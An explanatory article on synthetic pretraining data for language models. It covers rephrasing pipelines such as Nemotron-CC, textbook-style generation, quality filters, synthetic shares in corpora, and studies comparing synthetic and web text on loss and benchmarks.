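# Synthetic pretraining data and its effect on model knowledge, style and refusal behaviour

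## What is synthetic pretraining data, and how is it made?

Synthetic pretraining data is text that one language model (the generator) writes or rewrites so that developers can train another (the student) on it. The training corpus also includes natural data, which is web pages, books, code and other text that nobody generated for training models. Microsoft researchers made early use of synthetic data in 2023 to train phi-1, a small coding model. By 2026 the developers of several open models were using trillions of tokens of it. A token is the unit in which a model takes in text, either a short word or a piece of a longer one.

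### How a model learns from text

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. During training, a program runs through the corpus, compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and nudges the model's parameters (billions of adjustable numbers) so that the right tokens become more probable. The quantity that the program drives down is the loss, the average negative log probability of the true next token:

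$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ are the tokens of the text and $q$ is the probability the model assigns. If "the kettle is" is followed in the corpus by "boiling" seven times in ten and by "empty" three times in ten, the loss is lowest for a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula does not account for whether the text is true, so a mistake that many pages repeat ends up with a higher probability than a fact that appears on one obscure page.

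That is why the mix of text matters so much. If source $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the corpus, and $p_i$ is the distribution of texts in that source, the lowest possible loss belongs to the weighted blend

$$q^{*} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Developers choose how much weight each source gets in the training data, so they can repeat an encyclopaedia several times and leave out most of the web. Model-written text displaces other text, and it pulls the model being trained towards the generator's phrasing and selection of facts as well as the content the developers wanted. No real model matches the ideal blend of its sources, and a model of limited size may not learn a fact well enough to use it if that fact has very little weight.

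Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, produces the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Mid-training is a shorter run on selected data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a typical case. The chip maker NVIDIA pretrained the model of that name on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and 5 trillion chosen for quality, extended it to handle long documents, and then began post-training.

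The training stages overlap in the data they use. NVIDIA's pretraining corpus includes question-and-answer data of the kind usually used in post-training, as well as worked answers, written by another company's model, to multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios. A base model in 2026 may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

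### Why developers turned to model-written text

Good web text is scarce relative to what training runs now use. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Recycling the Web*, cites an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will use up the available internet text between 2026 and 2032. Most of that text is also low-quality material such as advertising, menus, spam and half-extracted tables. The filters behind the best open datasets discard up to 99% of what crawlers collect.

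Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating the same training text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied this finding to two well-known datasets filtered for quality, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which contain about 0.2 trillion and 1 trillion unique tokens after near-duplicates are removed. A 15-trillion-token training run on DCLM alone would take about fifteen passes.

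A developer in this position can loosen the filters, buy licensed text, or make new text. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to recover the discarded pages because they thought many of them held real information in bad prose. Su and colleagues wanted to do this too, and to reword the best pages so that a model could train on the same content again without repeating the same string of tokens.

### Three routes into a corpus

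Model-written text reaches a corpus by rephrasing, by textbook-style generation, or by accident.

In rephrasing, the generator rewrites a source document in another form while keeping its content. In textbook-style generation, it writes new educational text from a topic, an outline or a list of concepts, with no source content to preserve. Synthetic text also enters the corpus by accident, when people publish AI-written articles, product descriptions and forum answers on the web and crawlers collect them without labelling them as synthetic.

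Developers count AI-written web pages as natural data because they did not generate them for training. Nemotron-CC draws on crawls from 2013 to mid-2024, and NVIDIA has since added crawls from 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. An AI-written page that passes the quality filter can become a source document for synthetic data, so a generator processes text that a model already wrote. Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models and datasets, reports no degradation from such pages in its web corpus, FineWeb. A later section covers how common these pages are and how they affect later models.

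### A rephrasing pipeline, step by step

Nemotron-CC is the best-documented large example. Su and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the text from each page, kept the English text, removed duplicates and used classifiers to sort the documents into five quality levels. They passed documents from the lowest and highest levels to the generator. They left the middle levels unchanged because they had limited time and computing power.

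Long inputs made the generator oversimplify and drop detail, so Su and colleagues cut each document into segments, with limits between 512 and 2,000 tokens depending on the task. Each segment then went into a prompt. For the low-quality documents they used one prompt, which they took from WRAP, a rephrasing method that Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It asks for a paraphrase "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". The high-quality documents went through that prompt and four more:

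- up to eight questions of different types, with answers;
- a condensed version that keeps technical terms and examples;
- a passage restating the useful knowledge and ignoring the rest;
- an organised list of facts and figures.

Several of these prompts forbid the generator to add anything. The knowledge prompt also lists the disciplines that count, from the natural sciences to law and history, and tells the generator to disregard text without "useful facts or knowledge", which would exclude something like a personal account of a bad day at work.

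The generator was Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Su and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9, which both favour likely words. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so if "boiling" has a probability of 0.7 and "empty" 0.3, the generator writes "boiling" 84% of the time. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability and excludes the rest. Sampling therefore reduces the share of rare words at every token, before any student model trains on the output.

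Su and colleagues then cleaned up the generated text. They deleted unfinished outputs and anything under 50 tokens, and stripped formatting marks and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". They rejoined the rewritten segments of each document and appended the question-and-answer pairs to the segments they came from, so the question-and-answer part of the dataset also contains the original wording. They did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the source, and they name invented facts and loss of variety as open risks.

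Generators leave other traces in the data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's engineers, while preparing post-training data for a smaller model, had to remove samples in which the generator wrote that it was unable to translate a text, and others in which it sided with a particular nation or party.

NVIDIA's pipeline produced 0.34 trillion tokens from about 0.4 trillion tokens of low-quality text, and 1.5 trillion from 0.45 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The output totalled about two trillion tokens, and the source text was less than half that. People often say that NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens, which mistakes the size of the output for the size of the source.

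The last step is to mix the synthetic text with natural text. The full dataset combines the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens with 4.4 trillion natural ones. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared many recipes in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) and used equal parts synthetic and natural text as their standard mixture. Nguyen and colleagues added another filter before mixing. They rewrote every document in their pool and kept only the best-scoring tenth of the rewrites.

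A small invented example shows what the generator does to a document. Suppose the crawler has found this on a local history page:

> Grandad always said the Tolling Reach ferry was the best job on the river. It ran from 1911, or maybe 1912, until they opened the bridge in 1968. Twelve passengers a trip, a penny each, and no dogs unless he liked the look of them. CLICK HERE for more memories!!

Niklaus and colleagues have one prompt that asks for an FAQ, ordered from basic to advanced questions and readable without the original. The result might be:

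> *What was the Tolling Reach ferry?* It was a river ferry that carried twelve passengers per trip.
>
> *When did it operate?* The ferry operated from 1911 to 1968.
>
> *How much did a crossing cost?* The fare was one penny per passenger.
>
> *Why did the service end?* It closed when a bridge opened in 1968.

Another of their prompts asks for a table, followed by one question about it:

| Feature | Detail |
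|---|---|
| Period of service | 1911–1968 |
| Capacity | 12 passengers per trip |
| Fare | One penny |
| End of service | Opening of a bridge |

> *For how many years did the ferry run?* 57 years.

The rewrite removes the advertisement and states the facts in a form close to the questions a user might later ask. But it also removes "or maybe 1912", although the figure of 57 years depends on the date the writer was unsure of, and it omits the grandfather and the dogs. A faithful rewrite, as these prompts define it, keeps the factual claims but leaves out traces of the person who wrote them. Most of the effects on knowledge and style described in later sections start from this kind of trade-off.

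Pipelines differ in how closely the generator's output must follow the source document. Su and colleagues found a 12-billion-parameter model sufficient because they did not want the generator to supply knowledge of its own. In REWIRE, Nguyen and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more freedom. It had to identify a document's purpose, reason about how to serve that purpose, and write an improved version using its own knowledge. NVIDIA has since extended the idea to translating web pages from nine languages into English and Python programs into C++. For one science dataset, its engineers showed a generator a passage only as inspiration for a graduate-level question, then had it answer the question without the passage, so the result retains little of the source document.

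Generation costs less than one might expect. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher, puts the total computation at

$$C = 6\,P\,D + 2\,P_g\,D_g$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D$ the tokens it trains on, $P_g$ the parameters of the generator and $D_g$ the tokens it writes. Writing 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter generator takes about $4.6\times10^{22}$ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on all 6.3 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC takes about $3.0\times10^{23}$, so generation adds some 15%. This leaves out the work of reading the source text, which passes through the generator five times for the high-quality documents. By the same formula, reading adds roughly $6\times10^{22}$ operations and brings the extra cost to a little over a third. That is still affordable, since many later models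 can train on the same text.

### Textbook-style generation

The phi models used the other approach. For phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft had a generator write textbook passages and exercises about programming, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student on these and filtered web text. Tramel reports that phi-1 scored 50.6% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which is on a par with models ten times larger. In early 2024, Hugging Face made an open attempt at something similar across general subjects, called Cosmopedia. It used the model Mixtral to write 30 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, totalling 25 billion tokens. Hugging Face built the prompts from educational sources and clusters of web pages, so the topics still came from the web.

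That list is the hard part, because a generator that gets the same request a million times returns much the same text each time. NVIDIA had this problem when making programming exercises for Nemotron 3 Super, a mid-sized model in the same family as Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that prompts as bare as "Write a function" produced a high rate of duplicates. NVIDIA then had a model invent a title of five to eight words for each exercise and removed exercises whose titles matched.

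For a second dataset for the same model, the engineers used the usual remedy of varying the prompts. They collected 91 programming concepts, combined up to four at a time, and asked for up to five problems per combination. There are about 2.8 million such combinations, so five problems for each makes 14 million, the number they report. Another model wrote solutions. The engineers discarded any that imported extra libraries or did not parse as Python, and kept about 15 million problem-solution pairs. All the variety comes from the 91 concepts, which they had extracted from HumanEval, a small test that developers commonly use to evaluate such models.

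Tramel argues that this approach cannot supply the bulk of a corpus. Nobody can list everything a model should know, and the student will lack whatever the list omits, including abilities that users expect but never name. The web already contains this long tail of knowledge, so rephrasing web text can capture it without a list. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, a primer by a company that curates training data, adds that text written from scratch can contain only what the generator already knows, so it shares the generator's blind spots. The primer also links writing from scratch to model collapse, the progressive degradation of models trained on earlier models' output. DatologyAI sells rephrased data, so it has a commercial interest in how the two methods are ranked. Its point about knowledge is still sound, and it also applies, to a lesser degree, to any rephrasing method in which the generator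 is asked to improve on its source.

Textbook-style generation is still used where natural text is scarce or where a machine can check the result, as with code. Microsoft itself moved to mixing synthetic data with other data. According to Tramel, about 40% of the training data for phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic.

### What the filters keep

Before any rewriting, developers decide which natural text to keep. They use simple rules to drop some pages, such as those that are very short or full of repeated lines, and classifiers for the rest of the filtering. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is the usual point of reference.

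To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, a large instruction-following model, rate 460,000 sample web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. It then trained a much smaller model to predict the rating from the text, which reduced the compute needed enough to rate the whole web. Su and colleagues repeated the exercise with ratings from two other large models. They used an existing language model, left unchanged, to turn each document into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the rating. Researchers choose their own cutoff for high quality. Su and colleagues use FineWeb-Edu scores of 3 and above, while Niklaus and colleagues use only 4 and 5.

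This kind of score measures how closely a document resembles teaching material. Su and colleagues listed the websites that supplied the most high-scoring documents in one crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's list starts with the blogging service WordPress, followed by many dictionaries, encyclopaedias and homework sites, as well as the US National Institutes of Health and NASA. The DCLM classifier's list has LiveJournal, Fandom, IMDb, *The Wall Street Journal* and fanfiction.net near the top. Of all the documents that either classifier rated highly, both rated only 10% highly.

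What counts as "quality" depends on the standard a classifier's builders chose. An educational score favours explanation, definition and formal prose over fiction, gossip, diaries and small talk, even when those are well written. DCLM's classifier learned from popular answers in a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from OpenHermes, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. A filter built on such examples probably favours web pages that resemble an assistant's replies. If so, it shifts a corpus towards model-like text before a generator rewrites any of it.

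Su and colleagues reduced these biases by scoring every document with three classifiers and keeping the highest score. Across thirteen crawls, this classed 25% of the text as high quality, against 8% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone. Classifiers also make obvious mistakes. When NVIDIA ran its classifiers on machine-translated pages for Nemotron 3 Nano, they gave high scores to advertisements and everyday conversations. The engineers noticed only after training had begun, and they removed about a tenth of the tokens from the version of the data they released.

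Developers use harm filters to remove text that could help someone do damage or that is abusive or sexual, however well it is written. A page can therefore pass a quality filter and fail a harm filter, or the reverse. A clear university-level chapter on how a pathogen infects cells would earn a high educational score, but a developer worried about biological weapons might remove it because it teaches well. A misspelt post about somebody's holiday would fail the quality filter and pass the harm filter. Quality filters probably also remove a fair number of abusive threads, since these seldom look like teaching material. The quality levels in Nemotron-CC don't account for harm, so training a student model on the "high" level does not by itself keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

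### How much synthetic text developers use

The best figures come from developers who publish their recipes, such as Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Trinity Large model.

| Corpus or model | Date | Synthetic tokens | Whole corpus | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | February 2024 | 25 billion | 25 billion | Hugging Face |
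| Nemotron-CC | December 2024 | 1.9 trillion | 6.3 trillion | Su and colleagues |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | over 8 trillion | 20 trillion | Sirovatka and colleagues |

DatologyAI made Trinity's synthetic data, which consists of about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased English web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. The web part builds on BeyondWeb, a rephrasing framework the company introduced in 2025. If all of this data went into the 20-trillion-token mixture, the synthetic share was about 40%. DatologyAI's primer gives a higher figure of more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens alongside 10 trillion from the web, which would make the share about half. The technical report is more detailed, but public sources only narrow the share to between 40% and half. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens drawn proportionally from the mixture's three phases.

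The synthetic share is harder to state for Nemotron 3. For the Nano model, NVIDIA generated 2.1 trillion new tokens by running the five Nemotron-CC prompts over web pages of the second-highest quality level, which it had not rephrased before. It trained the model on 25 trillion tokens in total. For Ultra, web text makes up about 49% of the first phase of pretraining and 38% of the second. Those percentages include both filtered natural pages and rephrased ones, so neither figure is the synthetic share. Other categories, such as law, mathematics and code, also contain synthetic text.

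Developers also train models on synthetic text made by other developers. NVIDIA publishes most of its data, and another developer's technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), states that about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens come from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, counting both natural and synthetic text. Models at both companies have therefore trained on any habits that the generators introduced into the rewritten text.

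## Does synthetic text train better models than web text?

Synthetic text usually improves a model when developers mix it with natural text, but seldom when it replaces natural text altogether. The size of the measured improvement depends on which web text researchers compare the synthetic text with, and on whether they measure loss on held-out text (how well a model predicts documents it did not train on) or scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers). Two broad studies, one using each measure, arrive at different recipes.

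### Gains in loss

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from Common Crawl, without a quality filter. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model used such pages to write three kinds of synthetic text: Wikipedia-style articles, lists of questions and answers, and textbooks. The articles and question lists rephrased the pages. For the textbooks, Mistral wrote a ten-chapter outline from a page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so the textbooks kept little of the page's content. They tested the trained models on 14 kinds of English text, including patents, court opinions, film subtitles and novels, and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

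For a model with 1 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues describe the loss after $D$ training tokens with the formula

$$\hat{L}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain however much text of that kind the model saw. The other term shrinks with more data; $B$ sets its size and $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks. With $\beta$ at 0.3, for example, doubling the data cuts this term by 19%. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each mixture, using runs of up to 100 billion tokens. The curves predicted the loss of the 200-billion-token runs with an average error of 0.41%.

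At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A speed-up that large can correspond to a small difference in loss. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.60 after 100 billion tokens of web text, with $E$ at 2.30 and $\beta$ at 0.3. Five times as much web text would shrink the part of the loss above $E$ from 0.30 to about 0.19, bringing the loss to about 2.49. A mixture that reaches 2.49 after 100 billion tokens therefore counts as five times faster, although its loss is only about 0.11 lower. The speed-up also grows with the budget if the mixture has a lower $E$, because the web-only model's loss approaches a limit that the other model's loss can fall below.

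Models trained only on rephrased text did about as well as models trained only on Common Crawl. Models trained only on textbooks had a clearly higher loss. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did worse than web text.

Larger models also seem to tolerate less synthetic text. Kang and colleagues trained models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each and extrapolated their results to 400 billion parameters. In the extrapolation, purely rephrased text falls behind web text as models grow. This is weak evidence at most, because 400 billion parameters is far beyond the largest model they trained.

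To find the best share of synthetic text, they trained about 400 further models and concluded that it converges to about 30% for rephrased text. They tested shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so 30% is an interpolation. The main experiments partly support this figure, since mixtures with 33% did well. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

The study's main weakness is its baseline of unfiltered Common Crawl, which few developers in 2025 would have used to train a serious model. Turning a messy product page into a clean article removes some of the same noise that a filter would, so developers could probably get part of the speed-up by discarding such pages instead.

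### Gains on benchmarks

Niklaus and colleagues ran a more demanding test. For each recipe, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, usually half rephrased and half natural text. Both halves came from FineWeb-HQ, their name for the top-rated FineWeb pages. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, usually did the rephrasing. They changed one thing at a time and averaged the results of 12 benchmarks.

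The scores are not percentages of correct answers. DCLM, the best of the natural corpora, gets 3.90 on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question on which guessing would yield 50%. The numbers are useful for comparing recipes within this study and for little else. FineWeb-HQ alone scored 11.82 and DCLM alone 13.77. Four prompts that Niklaus and colleagues wrote themselves all beat both when mixed with web text:

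| Prompt | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half FineWeb-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with one question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Scores across runs with different random seeds had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49. The two-point gain from mixing web text with tutorials is therefore too large to be noise, but the 0.11-point gain for word problems is within the noise. On these benchmarks, the word problems did as well without web text as with it.

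The five Nemotron-CC prompts did less well on the same pages. The question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58. The Wikipedia-style paraphrase, the condensed version and the list of facts all scored between 13.1 and 13.2, and the passage of restated knowledge scored 11.81, the same as the untouched pages. Ordinary paraphrasing of FineWeb-HQ raised the score by about 1.3 points, but switching to unmodified DCLM text raised it by almost 2. Whether synthetic text beats web text therefore depends on which web text it is compared with.

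All the synthetic mixtures scored below DCLM on HellaSwag, which tests sensible continuations of everyday scenes, and on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The table mixture scored 7.38 on HellaSwag against 9.25 for DCLM, and 5.94 against 7.42 on PIQA. The detailed results suggest that the main cause is the educational filter, which removes everyday scenes, though Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of natural linguistic variety in rephrased text. FineWeb-HQ without any synthetic text scores only 7.51 and 5.73, while the pages that the educational classifier rates worst score 8.95 on HellaSwag. Rewriting lowers scores further when no natural text is mixed in, and tables alone scored 6.05 and 5.02. With DCLM as the natural half of the mixture and tutorials as the other half, HellaSwag recovered to 8.87 and PIQA to 7.28.

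### Why the best shares differ

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90%, this time with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter Hugging Face model, as the generator. The average score over their four prompts rose from 15.1 at 10% to 15.8 at 30% and 16.8 at 60%, then stayed level up to 90%. Their best range is 60% to 80%, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend.

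The choice of measure probably explains most of the difference. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human-written patents, novels and subtitles. Every synthetic token in the mixture replaces one that looks more like those texts, so a large synthetic share directly raises the loss. It hurts less on benchmarks made of short questions, and practice with questions improves scores on some of them.

How much web text to replace with synthetic text also depends on the baseline corpus. Unfiltered web text is broad. Kang and colleagues found that its word frequencies were closer to those of the test texts than any synthetic set's were, which is a reason to keep a lot of it despite its poor quality. FineWeb-HQ is already narrow, so replacing more of it loses less.

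The best share of synthetic text also depends on the prompt format. In the benchmark study, FAQs and tutorials levelled off at 60% synthetic text, while tables and word problems did best at 70% to 80%. In the loss study, the best share for question-and-answer text was about 50% in the smallest runs and nearer 30% in the larger ones.

The disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because performance changes little near either optimum. Kang and colleagues found little difference between mixtures with 33% and 67% rephrased text, though the larger share did slightly better at large data budgets. Neither study supports a precise ratio, but both support keeping a substantial amount of natural text unless a developer wants to add only word problems and cares only about question benchmarks.

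### Variety of style

Both studies trained most of their student models on fairly little data, so they provide less evidence about long training runs. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) argue that text in a single style helps early in training and then stops helping. The paper introduced BeyondWeb, and its authors work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

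The BeyondWeb paper compares training mixtures using models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the smallest trained on a trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion. Each mixture had 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and 40% synthetic text. At 8 billion parameters, the BeyondWeb mixture averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for RedPajama alone and 61.1% for a mixture with Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. Question-and-answer text and Cosmopedia's textbooks both gained an advantage over RedPajama early in training, which then levelled off, while the advantage of BeyondWeb, which uses many formats, kept growing.

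The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because BeyondWeb rewrites pages that DatologyAI had selected for quality from DCLM, whereas the question-and-answer text came from ordinary RedPajama pages. Cosmopedia was also at a disadvantage with the smallest model, which took 400 billion tokens (40% of a trillion) from a version containing about 27 billion. The model therefore went through the text about fifteen times, far more than the four passes after which repetition brings diminishing returns. The two larger models did so fewer than three times, so their curves are better evidence.

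A smaller experiment in the same paper controls for the source text. Maini, Dorna and colleagues took 10 billion tokens of selected web text and trained one model on them twice and another on the original plus a rephrased copy. The model trained on repeated text scored 45.5%, and the one trained with the rephrased copy scored 49.2%. The full BeyondWeb recipe reached 50.4%, so rephrasing accounted for most of the gain and the parts specific to BeyondWeb added about one point.

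Outsiders cannot check that last point because DatologyAI has not released the data. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts from the paper, "continue" and "summarize", and neither beat DCLM. But the DatologyAI team used those prompts as simple baselines, and reported that BeyondWeb beat them by about four points. Niklaus and colleagues' result is consistent with that, but they did not test the commercial BeyondWeb recipe. Their work lends some support to the general claim about variety, since a generator whose outputs nearly all began alike gave them worse data than a more erratic one.

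### Larger generators bring little

REWIRE is the best-known argument for using a large generator. Nguyen and colleagues reported that mixing its rewritten pages with filtered web text raised the average scores of models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points across 22 tasks. They argued that rewriting discarded pages requires a model that can reason about them.

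Other studies have confirmed that low-quality pages are worth rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of FineWeb-HQ with tutorials made from the worst-rated pages, and the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Maini, Dorna and colleagues trained on a mix of selected web text and low-quality pages and got a score of 45.6%, which rose to 48.6% when they rewrote the low-quality pages.

The need for a large generator has held up less well. With the word-problem prompt, Niklaus and colleagues compared five sizes of Gemma 3:

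| Generator | Score, 1.2-billion-parameter student | Score, 6.2-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Beyond 1 billion parameters, the differences are mostly no larger than a change of random seed produces. The exception is REWIRE's own, more elaborate prompt, with which the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.73 and the 4-billion-parameter model 14.58, while scores slipped again for larger models. Niklaus and colleagues think a prompt with several steps needs a somewhat more capable model to follow it.

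Kang and colleagues also found that gains stop above a certain generator size, but their threshold was higher. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced better rephrasings than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better on question-and-answer text and worse on articles. In the DatologyAI experiments, generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. The three groups used different prompts, model families and measures, so it isn't surprising that gains stopped at different generator sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

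This does not quite refute Nguyen and colleagues, because their claim was about poor pages and Niklaus and colleagues ran the REWIRE prompt on high-quality ones. For poor pages, the comparison of generator sizes covers only simpler prompts, with which a 12-billion-parameter model had no consistent advantage. The savings in computing time are large enough that most developers will accept the risk. Writing REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, while Niklaus and colleagues wrote the 486 billion tokens of their released dataset, FinePhrase, in about 14,700.

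### Where the gains come from

Researchers have offered several explanations for why training on rewritten text helps. The trained model might gain knowledge from the model that rewrote the text, or the rewritten text might contain more information per token, or it might simply resemble the benchmarks.

If synthetic text helped because of the generator's knowledge, more knowledgeable generators should produce better data. The plateau in generator size is evidence against this, as is a comparison of four model families by Maini, Dorna and colleagues. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores of the four generators and produced the best training text, though the spread was only one point. Niklaus and colleagues checked the arithmetic in SmolLM2's word problems and found 57% of the equations correct, against 79% for Qwen 3, an Alibaba model of the same size. Nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's word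 problems contained no digits. Models trained on SmolLM2's output still scored about two points higher across the four prompts than those trained on Qwen 3's. SmolLM2's post-training had included rewriting, which seems to matter more than correct arithmetic.

Some knowledge may still pass from the generator to the student. Even a 1-billion-parameter generator has trained on far more text than a student that sees 21 billion tokens. In one DatologyAI test, a Llama model wrote its own continuations of half-documents, and training on the result matched training on the same amount of fresh web text, at 46.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the Llama model may have added knowledge from its own training. The evidence shows that extra knowledge in the generator stops helping early, but it doesn't show that none is transferred.

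Direct evidence supports the density explanation, but the effect is modest. Maini, Dorna and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model summarise web pages, with no instruction to teach or explain. Models trained on the summaries scored about 47%, as did models trained on Cosmopedia, compared with 45.5% for repeated web text. So condensing pages worked about as well as having a larger model write textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues saw a similar small improvement from summaries, which scored 13.01 against 11.82 for the source pages. But density cannot explain why their question formats did much better than their summaries, or why Kang and colleagues got their speed-up from a prompt that asked for long articles with complete details.

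Resemblance to the benchmarks explains a good deal of synthetic text's advantage. The half-and-half mixture of word problems and web text scores 11.25 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2, where the model finds an answer in a given passage, and 5.47 points higher on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the other ten benchmarks together, it scores slightly lower. Among the four new prompts, word problems did best on the arithmetic test and tables did best on the test about tables.

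A small share of synthetic text also produces most of the gain. Replacing a tenth of FineWeb-HQ with synthetic text raises the score from 11.82 to 15.1, which is about two thirds of the largest gain at any ratio. A model learning the content of the documents would presumably need more synthetic text than that, but a model learning what a question and its answer look like might not. Niklaus and colleagues warn that one must separate general data quality from "benchmark-format alignment".

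Leaked test questions do not explain the better results from synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues searched their rephrased text for ten-word overlaps with the benchmarks and found them in 735 documents per billion tokens, slightly fewer than the 841 in the source text. REWIRE's released data had about 1,900, mostly matching HellaSwag and PIQA, so its scores on those two tests are somewhat suspect.

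Resemblance can't explain all of the gains. Kang and colleagues measured their speed-up on texts such as patents and novels, where practice with questions doesn't help. Maini, Dorna and colleagues raised the share of natural conversational text, such as forum answers and FAQs, from under 4% of the corpus to 50%. The average score rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, and nearly all of that gain came by the time the share reached 20%. A question format alone therefore helps little if nobody has chosen and cleaned the content.

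I can only roughly divide the effect between these explanations from the numbers. Cleaner and denser text lowers the loss, and practice with questions adds a good deal to the gain in small models that have trained briefly. That practice is useful because assistants answer questions, but post-training also teaches it easily. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Niklaus and colleagues post-trained their student models, so their results don't show how much of the lead would remain.

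### The conflict over SYNTH

One group did compare synthetic pretraining with web pretraining followed by post-training, and its results seem to contradict those of Niklaus and colleagues. The disagreement is about SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the company PleIAs generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. It contains queries, written-out reasoning and answers, plus some creative writing, arithmetic and editing tasks.

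In the benchmark study SYNTH scored 10.03, the lowest of the four existing synthetic corpora and well below DCLM's 13.77. According to *It's All Training* (2026), the PleIAs paper, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH averages 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. Models of the same design trained on web documents average 25.1% and 26.1%, a gap of 16 to 17 points. The two groups asked quite different things of their models:

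| | Niklaus and colleagues | *It's All Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.2 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 21 billion | 158 billion |
| Natural text | DCLM, FineWeb and others | Wikipedia, or educational PDFs |
| Post-training | None | None for SYNTH, about 100 million tokens for the others |
| Test questions | Three worked examples, answer as text | No examples, chat format, answer as a letter |

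Both web-trained models scored at about chance, which is 25% with four options. PleIAs had post-trained them on ordinary conversations and about 40,000 multiple-choice questions, because without this they produced no valid answers. The paper concludes that the advantage of SYNTH "is not only one of format", since the gap remained after post-training. But a score at chance doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it and can't turn it into the right letter. SYNTH also contains multiple-choice tasks, so the SYNTH model was trained on the format throughout pretraining.

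Niklaus and colleagues' test has the opposite bias. Their prompts don't require the student to choose a letter, so the scores can reflect what a web-trained model has learned. The test doesn't reward SYNTH for teaching the chat format, and their tokenizer wasn't built for the special notation in SYNTH's reasoning passages. About a fifth of the corpus is in languages other than English, while the benchmarks are in English. The student also saw only about a quarter of SYNTH, whereas the PleIAs model went through it twice. Even so, SYNTH came fairly close to FineWeb-HQ on a set of exam questions (11.23 against 12.15). It fell furthest behind on ARC (10.87 against 17.31) and on the trivia questions in TriviaQA (6.07 against 11.62). PleIAs also found its own models weak on the harder part of ARC, which it attributes to the limited set of source articles.

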